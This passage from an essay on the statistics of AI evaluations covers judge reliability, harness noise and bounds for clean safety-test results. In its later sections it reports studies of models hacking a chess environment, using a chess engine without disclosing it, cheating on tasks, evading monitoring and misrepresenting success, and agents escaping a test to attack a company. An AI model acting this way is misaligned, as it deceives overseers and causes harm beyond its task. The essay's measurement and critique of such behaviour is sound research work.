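Adding items shrinks every term except σ²ₛⱼ/nⱼ. Let σ²ₛ be the variance of the systems' true scores. The reliability of a ranking is σ²ₛ divided by the sum of σ²ₛ and the error variance, so it would be 1 if there were no error. With one judge and unlimited items, it approaches

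σ²ₛ/(σ²ₛ + σ²ₛⱼ).

Anand calls this limit the ceiling. It has the same cause as the shared wording effect, which also survives any number of items.

To measure it, Anand had nine judges score responses from 0 to 5, three times each. The responses came from 42 systems, built from 14 models, answering questions from three public benchmarks and a fourth set that Anand had selected because systems scored very differently on them. The nine judges included an old model, a deliberately weak one, and a duplicate of another judge reached through a different provider. Without those three, the panel has six current models, which is closer to what an evaluator would use.

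| Item set | Ceiling, six current judges | Ceiling, all nine judges | Current judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 with 30 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.798 | 0.600 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.829 | 0.706 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.918 | 0.792 | 1 |
| Anand's selected questions | 0.929 | 0.746 | 1 |

By convention, researchers often ask for a reliability of at least 0.8. On MT-Bench, which has 80 open-ended questions, the estimated ceiling with one current judge is 0.798, however many items are added. This is just below the threshold, and the 95% interval of 0.68 to 0.87 includes it. The ceiling also depends heavily on which judges count as acceptable, so a reliability figure means little unless the evaluator names the panel.

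In the nine-judge panel, one judge scoring 30 MT-Bench questions could reliably detect a difference between two systems only if it was at least 0.63 points. With 80 questions the threshold was 0.54, and Anand's variance estimates imply that it would stay just under 0.5 even with unlimited questions. Anand then converted 17 MT-Bench improvements from published papers to the same scale. Their median was 0.17 points, and all 17 were too small to detect.

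These improvements may still be real. The nine-judge panel and Anand's generic scoring instructions make the threshold higher than it would be with better judges and MT-Bench's own instructions. The threshold also applies only to claims that a system is better according to judges in general. If a paper claims only that a system scores higher with one named judge, the judge is a fixed factor and σ²ₛⱼ drops out.

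When models score close together, their ranking is hardly better than a coin toss. Neighbouring systems in the true top ten differed by about 0.01 points on average, and one judge would put such a pair in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time. Three judges would do little better. A gap this small has little practical importance, but people care which model ranks first. The usual error bar doesn't include this uncertainty, because a bootstrap that resamples only items ignores the judge. In Anand's data, it understated the uncertainty by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8.

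### Better questions and more varied judges

Anand's title refers to a cheaper solution than hiring more judges, which is to ask which of two answers is better instead of how good each one is. In a smaller experiment, four judges compared systems with a fixed baseline this way. The judges hardly differed in which systems they favoured, and the ceiling for one judge rose to 0.986. That figure is imprecise because there were only 11 systems, but even the lower end of its interval (0.934) is slightly above the highest ceiling in the table.

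Comparing answers in pairs introduces a bias toward the answer the judge sees first. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. The median improvement among 53 published win rates was 7.0 points, so presentation order alone could produce an improvement of typical size. The advantage varied between systems and reached 25 points for one, so evaluators should show each pair in both orders.

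Evaluators who add judges need to add different models. Anand's duplicate judge, which had the same weights as another judge but a different provider, added at most 5% as much disagreement as a distinct model did. Among five open judges, disagreement was about twice as large between model families as within them. Repeated calls to the same judge can also add less information than they seem to. At first, 99.8% of Anand's repeats were exact copies, because the software that passed requests to the judges was returning stored replies. Anyone who missed this would have concluded that the judges were almost perfectly consistent.

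A varied panel of judges can still share a bias. On a set of news summaries, increasing the panel from one judge to nine and the items from ten to fifty raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96, but raised agreement with human experts (Kendall's τ) only from 0.60 to 0.71. Human raters have favourites too, and the experts' preferences were stronger than the language models', relative to the real differences between systems.

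### How much the harness matters

An agent's scaffold is the part of the harness that gives it tools. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that changing the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

Rerunning the same agent also changes the score, so part of any such gap is due to chance. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) found that single-pass scores on the same benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, with a standard deviation above 1.5 points even at temperature zero.

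In *Harness-Bench*, the largest comparison of harnesses, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office and software tasks, once per combination. For nine of the models, the best and worst harnesses were 5.0 to 9.5 points apart. If single runs had a standard deviation of 1.5 points here too, seven equally good harnesses would typically spread over about 4 points by chance, so the smallest of these gaps are weak evidence that the harnesses differ. The gap was much larger for the tenth model, Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 65.1 in one harness and 25.9 in another.

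The harness also changed which model scored higher. DeepSeek-V4-Pro beat Kimi-K3 by 8.7 points in Claude Code and lost to it by 3.0 in OpenClaw. An evaluator who used only one of these harnesses would have 274 tasks but only one replicate for the claim that one model is the better agent across harnesses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a similar reversal on another coding benchmark, where adding one search tool switched the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

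Other studies disagree about whether the model or the harness matters more. In *DeltaScience* (2026), which tests agents on scientific problems, moving one model to a different harness raised its score by 11.0 points (95% interval 6.7 to 15.4), about twice the effect of changing the model within a harness. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), where agents organise scattered information, the average effect of each harness was under one point, while the models' averages spanned 27 points. The *DeltaScience* ratio comes from a few swaps between particular models and harnesses, so it would change with a wider range of models.

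In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) ran every combination of five open models and five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. On average, the model accounted for 58% of the variance in scores, the harness for 12%, particular pairings of model and harness for another 12%, and reruns for 18%. On the two kinds of task where they checked, the harnesses differed mostly in how often the agent delivered an answer. With one model, the ZeroClaw harness hit the one-hour limit in 50 of 96 attempts at clinical calculations. When every harness produced an answer, the scores were usually within 6 points of each other. A low score can therefore reflect unfinished work more than poor medical reasoning.

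The harness can be a fixed factor. A company choosing between two coding products only needs to know how each model performs in the harness it is sold with. Epoch AI accordingly suggests comparing models in a standard harness, but using leading products such as Claude Code to find out what the best agents can do.

### Machines, providers and dates

An agent's programs run on the evaluator's machines, and a program that runs out of memory fails even if the code is correct. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports a 6-point difference in Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores between the most generous and the most restricted machine settings (p < 0.01), which is more than the gap between top models on many leaderboards.

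Terminal-Bench 4.0 set its resources using Anthropic's method. Its organisers ran the tasks with ample resources, then chose settings that no longer affected the scores, with an eight-hour time limit for every task. Most frontier models now rarely run out of time, though Claude Sonnet 5, which used more than three times as many tokens as Claude Opus 5, sometimes still does. The organisers also treat old results as incomparable after any change to an agent's resources and require a rerun.

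Providers also introduce errors. When Epoch AI tested several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers' servers, every model's score varied by provider. Some providers refused requests when busy, and others cut answers short. One ignored the setting for how long the model should reason, so the model scored the same at all three levels. Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers in this experiment, which it does not normally do, so the differences partly reflect how reliable the servers were.

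Providers were worse at serving a newer model than established ones, and Epoch AI notes that launch bugs tend to be fixed over time, so a model may score lower in its first week than a month later. Evaluators also change their tools. Epoch AI "significantly upgraded" its scaffold for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, according to the benchmark's page, so a difference in scores between a model tested in January and one tested in March could reflect the scaffold as well as the model.

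Runs that share infrastructure can influence one another. In August 2026, the evaluator METR found that supposedly isolated agents had communicated during a test, so their runs were not independent.

### Interspersion

Hurlbert's general defence against such accidents was interspersion, mixing the treatments together in space and time. In one of his examples, a researcher adds the insecticide DDT to the four tanks at one end of a bench and keeps the four at the other end as controls. Somebody leaves an open bottle of formaldehyde near the controls for an afternoon. The fumes harm the plankton there, and the researcher wrongly concludes that DDT stimulates their photosynthesis. If the treated and control tanks had alternated, the fumes would have harmed both. The results would have been noisier, but the two groups' averages would have stayed close together.

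Running models side by side instead of one after another can keep a temporary fault in the test setup from biasing the comparison. For example, say two models are equally good, and a fault lowers every success rate by 10 points during the afternoon. If model A runs in the morning and model B in the afternoon, B looks 10 points worse. If each model does half its runs in each session, both lose 5 points and the expected difference is zero.

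Evaluators can schedule test sessions in blocks. In each block, every model is tested on the same items, on the same type of machine and within the same hour or so, in random order. Comparing models within each block removes any effect common to the whole block. Randomizing the whole schedule without blocks is riskier when there are few sessions. With four sessions for each of two models, there is a 3% chance that one model gets the first four and the other gets the last four. With three sessions each, the chance is 10%. Hurlbert recommended using blocks, or rejecting a poorly mixed layout and drawing another.

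The evaluator can also shuffle the responses from all the models before scoring, remove the model names, and have every judge score a mixture of them in the same period. When a new model comes out months later, the evaluator can rerun an old one alongside it to check whether the setup has changed.

A fault that affects every model may barely change their ranking. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points, yet the agents' order hardly changed (rank correlation 0.958). But comparing one agent's score from before the fixes with another's from after them could have given the second agent a false lead of up to 12 points.

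Interspersion cannot remove an effect that differs between models. A short time limit hurts a slow model more than a fast one in every block, and a judge biased towards one model favours it in every batch. Evaluators need several time limits or several judges to measure how much such effects vary. Some factors also cannot be interspersed. If a closed model is available only from its developer, the evaluator cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the provider, and can compare only the services as delivered.

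It also doesn't protect claims about a single model's level. In the earlier example of a developer with a safety threshold of 52%, a fault that crashes one run in ten could lower a model's measured rate from a true 55% to about 50%. Every other model in the test would drop too, so the ranking would look normal.

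## What do safety tests show when the prompts come from a few scenarios?

Many safety tests look for behaviour that a developer hopes never to see, such as a model giving useful help with a biological weapon. Suppose an evaluator sends 1,000 harmful requests and the model refuses them all. The observed failure rate, p, is zero, so p(1 − p) in the usual standard error formula is also zero, and the 95% interval runs from 0% to 0%. That interval is too narrow, because a model that fails once in 2,000 requests would still refuse all 1,000 about 61% of the time.

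### The rule of three

If a model fails each of n independent trials with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound on p is about 3/n, or 0.3% for 1,000 independent requests.

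This is the rule of three, which medical researchers have used for decades. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the exact formula for small early trials in which no patient suffers a particular harm. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require drug companies to use the rule for side effects that never appeared in their trials. Similarly, if a model shows a behavior in all n trials, the 95% lower bound on the rate of that behavior is about 1 − 3/n.

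### A thousand prompts from forty templates

Now suppose the 1,000 requests are 25 versions of each of 40 templates. One template might ask the model to play a chemist in a novel, with a different substance in each version. The versions are clones, so the templates are the units for a claim about harmful requests in general.

With 25 versions per template, the design effect is 1 + 24ρ. A quick correction is to divide 1,000 by the design effect and put the resulting effective sample size into the rule of three. The third column below does this:

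| ρ | Effective sample size | Bound from the rule of three | Bound from a beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 294 | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 77 | 3.9% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 40 | 7.5% | 7.2% |

The last row counts each template as one observation. Its bound is about 7%, more than twenty times the bound for independent prompts. The small gap between the two columns comes only from rounding in the 3/n approximation.

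The quick correction is a heuristic. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that the design effect describes the variance of an average, whereas the binomial formula needs a whole number of independent trials. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model instead, like the one Zhang and Martinez used for repeated ratings by a judge. Each template has its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution with mean μ. With s = (1 − ρ)/ρ, the chance that a template produces no failures in m versions is the product

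[1 − μs/s] × [1 − μs/(s + 1)] × … × [1 − μs/(s + m − 1)].

Raising this to the power of 40, setting it equal to 0.05 and solving for μ gives the last column.

The beta-binomial bounds are lower because they depend on the chance of seeing at least one failure. When ρ is 0.5, 25 versions of a template count as about 1.9 independent prompts under the design effect. Under the beta-binomial model, they are about as likely to expose a failure as 3.8 independent prompts, because a template with a low but positive failure rate has 25 chances to produce a failure.

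The beta-binomial model can also be wrong, because failure rates can vary between templates in different ways and still give the same ρ. For example, if about 93% of templates never produce a failure and the rest produce one in about half of their versions, ρ is still 0.5, but the bound is 3.7%, nearly the same as the quick correction gives. This pattern is plausible for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), because a trick that works on one request often works on many others.

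An evaluator who doesn't want to rely on either model can count templates. None of the 40 produced a failure in 25 versions, so with 95% confidence at most 7.2% of such templates would. The same bound applies to the overall failure rate, because a template is at least as likely to fail somewhere in 25 versions as on a single one. The bound holds for any ρ, but it assumes that the 40 templates are independent draws from the kinds of request that the claim covers.

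### Why a clean result cannot supply ρ

Evaluators normally estimate ρ by comparing the variation between templates with the variation within them, but when every score is zero, there is no variation of either kind. The standard estimate of the design effect divides the estimated variance of the observed rate by p(1 − p)/n (Franco et al., 2014). With no failures, both are zero, so the estimate is undefined.

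In *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts*, Graubard and Korn (1998) proposed a simple modification of the binomial interval for rare outcomes in clustered surveys. As Gray, Haslett and Kuzmicich describe it in *Confidence intervals for proportions estimated from complex sample designs*, the method uses the quick correction, dividing the sample size by the estimated design effect. In Graubard and Korn's limited simulations, their intervals contained the true value more reliably than several common alternatives. The shortcut therefore has a better record than Kaur's objection suggests, but it has the same limit in surveys, because it needs at least a few positive cases to estimate the design effect. The manual for *svyciprop*, a widely available function for survey intervals, warns that none of its methods work when the observed proportion is exactly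 0 or 1.

The evaluator therefore has to get ρ from another source, such as earlier research on similar data. *Prevalence of post-traumatic symptomatology and anxiety*, a survey of care home workers in northern Italy, found no published value for care homes and assumed 0.05, based on other studies of people. Its own data later gave 0.08. With 25 prompts per template, that difference would raise the design effect from 2.2 to 2.9.

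Borrowing a value of ρ is riskier when it comes from a much more common behaviour. In *Intraclass correlation coefficients in the Brazilian network for surveillance*, a study of severe complications in pregnancy, ρ was 0.33 for severe hypertension, which affected 18% of the women, but 0.005 for uterine rupture, which affected 0.3%. Rarer complications generally had lower values. If rare failures of language models follow the same pattern, a ρ taken from accuracy on school mathematics will be much too high for them. But an evaluator can't assume that rare failures have a low ρ, because a jailbreak that works on nearly every request could easily produce a high ρ even when the overall failure rate is low.

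Another option is to assume a value of ρ near the top of the plausible range. *Assessing the burden of dengue among household members in Alaminos, Laguna* assumed a value of about 0.4 for people in the same household, on the grounds that larger values are uncommon. Model evaluators may do better to run the same prompts on a model that does fail, such as an earlier version or one without safety training, and estimate ρ from those results. This uses the right templates, though the two models may have different weaknesses. Reporting the bound for several values of ρ, as in the table above, shows how much the conclusion depends on the assumption.

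### What a clean result is worth

Kaur's paper is mainly about how far a clean result should change anyone's mind. It compares two hypotheses, that a model's failure rate is p and that it is only half of p. The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly n refusals in a row favour the lower rate, is

[(1 − p/2)/(1 − p)]ⁿ.

AdvBench is a public set of 520 harmful prompts. If a model passes every prompt, the result favours a failure rate of 0.5% over 1% by about 14 to 1, but it favours 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1, which is hardly any evidence. A model that fails on 0.1% of prompts would pass all 520 about 59% of the time. To keep the chance of such a false pass below 5%, an evaluator needs 299 independent prompts if the true failure rate is 1%, but 29,956 if it is 0.01%.

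Kaur argues from this that people who call safety benchmarks worthless have overcorrected. The benchmarks are informative about common failures, but no test of practical size can provide the evidence needed about the rarest and most catastrophic ones, so developers will need another kind of evidence for those.

All these numbers assume independent prompts, so they are the best case. If each template had produced 25 of AdvBench's prompts, with a ρ of 0.1, the effective sample size would be about 153, and by the quick correction the ratio of 14 to 1 would fall to about 2 to 1. I would not treat this as an estimate for AdvBench, but it shows that even the encouraging half of Kaur's argument depends on where the prompts came from.

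Human red-teaming, in which people probe a model for weaknesses, raises the same question about what counts as one trial. An expert may send a hundred messages, adapting each one to the model's last reply. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial because the messages depend on one another. A second trial starts over with a different operator or seed and carries nothing over from the first.

### Four flagged prompts in a model card

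Kaur applies this to the 2023 model card for Claude 2, Anthropic's published description of the model and its test results. As Kaur reads it, Anthropic tested the model on 328 held-out prompts, and four responses were judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Four out of 328 is 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%.

Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total. The four cases are prompts, so dividing four by 1,640 responses would mix two units. Kaur argues that a claim about deployment concerns the rate per response, because users receive responses, and that nobody can calculate this rate from the card. The card describes clustering in words when it reports that about half of the sampled responses were affected in one of the four cases.

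Readers can still estimate a rough range from the card. If a prompt was flagged when at least one of its five responses was harmful, there were between 4 and 20 harmful responses, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total. That range describes only these prompts. For estimating the rate on new prompts, the sample size is at most 328, and it is smaller if some of the prompts are variations on the same trick. Stating the unit and an estimate of ρ would have resolved most of this uncertainty, but Kaur finds that developers almost never do so.

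### High rates in one scenario

Testing on only a few scenarios causes the same problem when the failure rate is high. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game's environment in 88% of its runs. An earlier model, o1-preview, tried to in 36% of 123 runs.

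For o1-preview, the standard error is 4.3 points, so its cheating rate in this scenario is probably between 28% and 44%. A thousand more games would narrow that range but would not show how often o1-preview cheats at other work, such as fixing software. The designers chose a scenario in which the model could not win honestly.

A small change to a scenario can also move the rate from one extreme to the other. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) repeated a later chess test on OpenAI's Astra. The prompt said the test measured the model's ability to play chess, and a chess engine was available on the machine. Astra used the engine in all 20 runs and never disclosed it. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model can work out through its own reasoning. In all five runs with this definition, Astra read it, stopped using the engine and lost.

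Five runs are enough for this comparison. By the exact version of the rule of three, 20 out of 20 puts the rate with the original prompt above 86%, and zero out of five puts the rate with the definition below 45%, so the definition clearly changed Astra's behaviour in this game. Neither rate measures Astra's general tendency to cheat. Hoang doubts that the first one measures cheating at all, since a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability.

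Testing many variants of one task gives less evidence about general behaviour than testing the same number of different tasks. *When agents prefer hacking to failure*, a student project, tested four models in 24 scenarios. The scenarios varied the threats, difficulties and prohibitions, but all used the same simple sorting task. They can show how a threat or a prohibition changes behaviour on that task, but they count as only one replicate for a claim about coding tasks in general.

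### Gray Swan's 25 scenarios

The reward hacking score in *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Of the 20 models, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest score, at 0.8%, and Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios come from 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant, and that Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest score, at 62.8%.

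Averaging by scenario is sound because scenarios with more runs don't get more weight. The large differences also remain whichever unit is used. Because scores must fall between 0% and 100%, the standard error for Gemini 3.8 Flash is at most about 15 points, even with the 11 environments as equally weighted units. Its score is still far above Astra's with an error that large.

The low scores are harder to interpret. Astra's rates in the 25 scenarios add up to 20 percentage points, so its whole score could come from a single scenario in which it cheats 20% of the time. If another model never cheated in any of the scenarios, the 95% upper bound on its cheating rate in new scenarios would be 11%, treating each scenario as one independent unit, as with the 40 templates. Treating each environment as one unit would raise the bound to 24%. These are worst-case bounds, but repeating the same 25 scenarios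 more times would not lower them.

Faisal notes that the published intervals are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the leading models is uncertain even on the kinds of task tested.

News coverage drew a broader conclusion than the scores support. The headline of *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes a claim that such cheating is a sign of worse trouble where the stakes are higher. That may be true, and Faisal cites Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. But that research is separate evidence, because the tracker's average describes only its own scenarios and high-stakes settings are a different population.

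*Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder variants, perhaps because honest solutions were harder to find. Simple changes that made the environments harder to exploit cut the cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 88%. An average rate over scenarios therefore depends on how many hard or easily exploited scenarios the designers included.

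### Rates from work that nobody staged

Evaluators can avoid part of this problem by counting misbehaviour in work that was not designed to provoke it. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of evading monitoring in around 2% and of misrepresenting success in another 2% or so. If the sessions were independent, the standard error of each rate would be 0.15 points. Sessions by one developer on one project probably resemble each other, so the true standard error is larger, but the sessions at least come from the kind of work the claim is about.

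The drawback is that researchers have to search for the misbehaviour. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used a language model as a monitor to look for cheating in its existing evaluations, none of which had prompted models to cheat. It calls the resulting rates lower-bound estimates because the monitor may miss cases. In a similar search, NIST had people confirm every case of successful cheating, but it still warns readers to treat its figures as what its current tool detected, not as an absolute claim about any model. A larger sample does not correct for cases that a monitor misses every time.

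### One clear case as proof

Researchers who build a single scenario often want to show only that a behaviour is possible, which is a good defence of the design. One verified instance is then enough, as in Oksanen's argument for unreplicated experiments. A rate of 5% in Palisade's experiment would have shown that the behaviour is possible just as well as 88%.

Kaur expresses this as likelihood ratios. If a procedure produces false alarms with probability ε, a reproduced failure favours the hypothesis that the model is capable of the behaviour by 1/ε to 1, or 100 to 1 when ε is 1%. A clean result hardly changes the odds, because a capable model that rarely shows the behaviour would probably have produced one too.

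To replicate an existence claim, someone has to check that the case is real. This means reading the transcript, ruling out a fault in the harness or the judge, and deciding whether the action was what the claim says it was. Hoang's objection about the chess engine is about the last step, and running the original prompt another thousand times would not answer it.

Evidence that a model can do something is also limited to the setting where it was observed. A model that cheats in a staged chess game might not cheat in real use. But Faisal recounts a real incident from July 2026, in which OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked the company Hugging Face. This one case proves that such an attack can happen. However, roughly 1,200 agents in the test had been exchanging messages, so they are closer to one replicate than to 1,200 for estimating how often it happens.

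A single failure can prove that a model is capable of a harmful response and also suggest that it gives one less often than people feared. Suppose a model gives one harmful response to 520 independent prompts, and an evaluator wants to know whether its failure rate is 1% or 0.5%. We would expect about five failures at 1% and between two and three at 0.5%. Kaur calculates that seeing only one favours the lower rate by about 7 to 1.

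## How do published evaluation reports overstate certainty?

Most papers that introduce a benchmark give no measure of uncertainty. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 such papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16% used an uncertainty estimate or a statistical test to compare results. This figure is approximate, because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately. It also counts any error bar, whether or not it suited the claim.

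Only 7% of the benchmarks in the review relied entirely on random sampling, in which the researcher defines a space of possible tasks and draws from it at random, while 12% relied entirely on datasets that were easy to get. An error bar for performance on similar items assumes something like a random sample, which few of these benchmarks have. Researchers enlarged nearly half of the benchmarks with synthetic examples, which can add many more items than sources.

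### Six results from late 2026

Developers usually give more detail in a system card, a document released with the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, came out in September. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) accompanied the release of their successors in November. The table below includes four results from the September card, one from OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, and one from AA-3D, a public leaderboard for building interactive 3D scenes, as reported in EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026). A dash means the number was not reported with the claim.

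| Result | Items and sources | Runs per item | Error bar | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0: Fable 5.1, 55.8% | 66 command-line tasks | 15 | ± 1.6 to 2 points, apparently from counting every trial | The score, and agreement with the public leaderboard |
| Terminal-Bench-Science: Fable 5.1, 52.6% | 70 tasks by scientists in several fields | 10 | ± 3.5 to 4.5 points, mostly from differences between tasks | Among the model's largest gains |
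| ArXivMath: Mythos 5.1, 91.33% | 49 problems from one month's research papers | 4 | — | A higher score than GPT-5.6 Sol's 86.73% |
| Legal Agent Benchmark: Fable 5.1, 19.09% | 1,235 tasks in 24 practice areas | 5 | ± 0.92, of an unstated kind | The score |
| Flags for severe misbehaviour: GPT-6 Astra | Over 54,000 internal coding tasks | — | — | Roughly half as many as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| AA-3D: Fable 5.2, 1,271 Elo | 55 scene-building tasks | — | 95% interval from 1,246 to 1,297 | First place, by 67 points |

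### Trials counted as tasks

Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 15 times and Mythos 5.1 ten times on each Terminal-Bench 4.0 task, and gives a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points for every model. It doesn't explain how it calculated these errors, but they are consistent with treating every trial as an independent replicate. Under that assumption, Fable 5.1's score of 55.8% over 990 trials has a standard error of √(0.558 × 0.442/990), or 1.6 points, and Mythos 5.1's score of 60.9% over 660 trials has a standard error of 1.9 points.

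If the 66 tasks are the units, a standard error of 1.6 points would require the task averages to have a standard deviation of only 13 points. Averages of 15 runs would vary that much by chance even if Fable 5.1 were equally likely to succeed on every task. The stated standard error is therefore correct for generalizing to new tasks only if all 66 are equally hard for the model, which is unlikely for a set that includes formal proofs, physics simulations and GPU programming.

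Anthropic handles Terminal-Bench-Science much better in the next section of the card. Counting trials would have given standard errors of 1.6 to 1.9 points there too, but the card gives 3.5 to 4.5. Anthropic explains that any given model solves two-thirds of the tasks either at least 80% or at most 20% of the time, so most of the uncertainty comes from the tasks. Those standard errors imply an intraclass correlation of around 0.5. If Terminal-Bench 4.0 has a similar correlation, its standard error for new tasks is about 4.5 points, more than twice the stated figure.

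The correction matters less for some claims than for others. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Fable 5.1 leads Claude Opus 5 by 23.6 points, which is more than three standard errors even without accounting for both models having done the same tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, it leads by 3.5 points, which isn't significant even with the narrow error bars.

Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic avoids a far larger error of this kind. ProgramBench asks a model to rebuild existing programs and grades the results with more than 247,000 small tests. An evaluator who treated each test as an independent replicate would get a standard error of less than a tenth of a point. For its charts comparing single agents with teams of agents, Anthropic instead computed intervals from the variation across the 166 programs it used.

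Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.1's behaviour also has a sound design. The averages cover about 4,150 investigations per model, two from each starting scenario, with a different investigator model running each one. Correlation within these pairs can at most double the variance of an average (a design effect of 2). Even if Anthropic's bootstrap resampled single investigations, the correct interval for new scenarios would therefore be at most 1.4 times as wide as the reported one, provided that the scenarios are independent.

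### A plus-or-minus sign with no label

For the Legal Agent Benchmark, Anthropic reports "± 0.92, n=5". The n is the number of runs, but the card does not define the 0.92. It could be the standard deviation of the five run scores or the half-width of a 95% interval based on those runs. Neither would account for uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which is the fault Wang found in earlier Terminal-Bench intervals. The 0.92 could also be a standard error calculated across tasks, in which case the 95% interval would extend 1.8 points either side of the score.

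Readers can often put limits on the missing number themselves. If a model scores p on k items with r runs each, and every run scores one or zero, the standard error for new items should lie between

√(p(1 − p)/(kr)) and √(p(1 − p)/k).

The standard error is at its lower limit when every item is equally hard for the model, and at its upper limit when the model gets the same result on an item every time. For Fable 5.1's 19.09%, the limits are 0.5 and 1.1 points. These limits apply if each task has its own source, so tasks built from shared documents could raise the standard error. But with more than 1,200 tasks, the ambiguity matters little.

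Harvey, the company behind the benchmark, also keeps 120 problems private. Artificial Analysis ran them with its own harness and a slightly lower effort setting, and Fable 5.1 passed 16.7%. The standard error is up to 3.4 points, so this result is consistent with the public one. The private run is also better evidence about performance on new tasks than a sixth run of the public tasks would have been.

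### Many runs of a short test

Artificial Analysis ran the 30 competition problems of AIME25 ten times each. Repeating a small set of problems this way produces a smooth average and a score with several digits. On ArXivMath, which is a little larger, Mythos 5.1 answered 49 problems four times each and scored 91.33%, or 179 correct answers out of 196. By the limits above, the standard error for new problems is between 2.0 and 4.0 points, so the two decimal places mean very little.

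If GPT-5.6 Sol was also run four times, its 86.73% would be 170 correct answers. The gap between the two models would then be nine answers, which as few as three problems could explain. Anthropic prints the two scores side by side without calling the difference significant. It also warns that Mythos 5.1's training data may have included some of the June papers on which the problems are based. Such a leak could raise the model's score on many problems at once, and standard errors would not account for it.

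ArXivMath has one advantage over a fixed list of competition problems because MathArena, which maintains it, extracts new problems from recent papers every month. A model's developer can therefore test a claim about research mathematics on a new sample of problems instead of rerunning the old ones.

In CritPT-Corrected, each model attempts 71 physics problems 16 times each, for a total of 1,136 attempts. If a model succeeds on half of them, treating every attempt as independent would give a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. The standard error for estimating its score on new problems could be as high as 5.9 points.

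### Scores with no error bar

The summary table in Anthropic's card puts the best score on each benchmark in bold and gives no error bars. On SWE-bench Pro, it shows Fable 5.1 ahead of Fable 5 by 81.2% to 80%. Leaderboards give the same impression of certainty. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* opens with a score of 65 on the company's Intelligence Index and first place among 74 models, with no interval for the score or the rank. The index combines several benchmarks, which are a small sample if a reader takes the index as a measure of general intelligence.

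A result based on many tasks still needs an error bar. OpenAI's comparison of Astra with Sol used more than 54,000 tasks, but the precision of "roughly half as many flags" depends mainly on the number of flags. The 95% interval for the ratio would be about 0.29 to 0.86 with 20 flags against 40, and 0.42 to 0.59 with 200 against 400. Both calculations treat the flags as independent, but several flags from one software project may have a common cause.

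OpenAI reports in Astra's system card that the model's monitorability, or how easily a monitor can detect its misbehaviour, is lower than Sol's. Some of the drop in flags could therefore come from cases that the monitor missed, which no interval would reveal.

Some claims need no error bar. For example, Anthropic announced that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, and one checked proof is enough to show that this is possible.

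### Overlapping intervals read as a test

Readers often compare two models' error bars by eye and conclude that the models differ if the bars are separate, or are equal if they overlap. Suppose the two scores are independent and each has a standard error of s. Their 95% intervals separate only when the scores are more than 3.9s apart, but the difference is already significant at the 5% level at about 2.8s. When the models answered the same items, the threshold for significance is usually lower.

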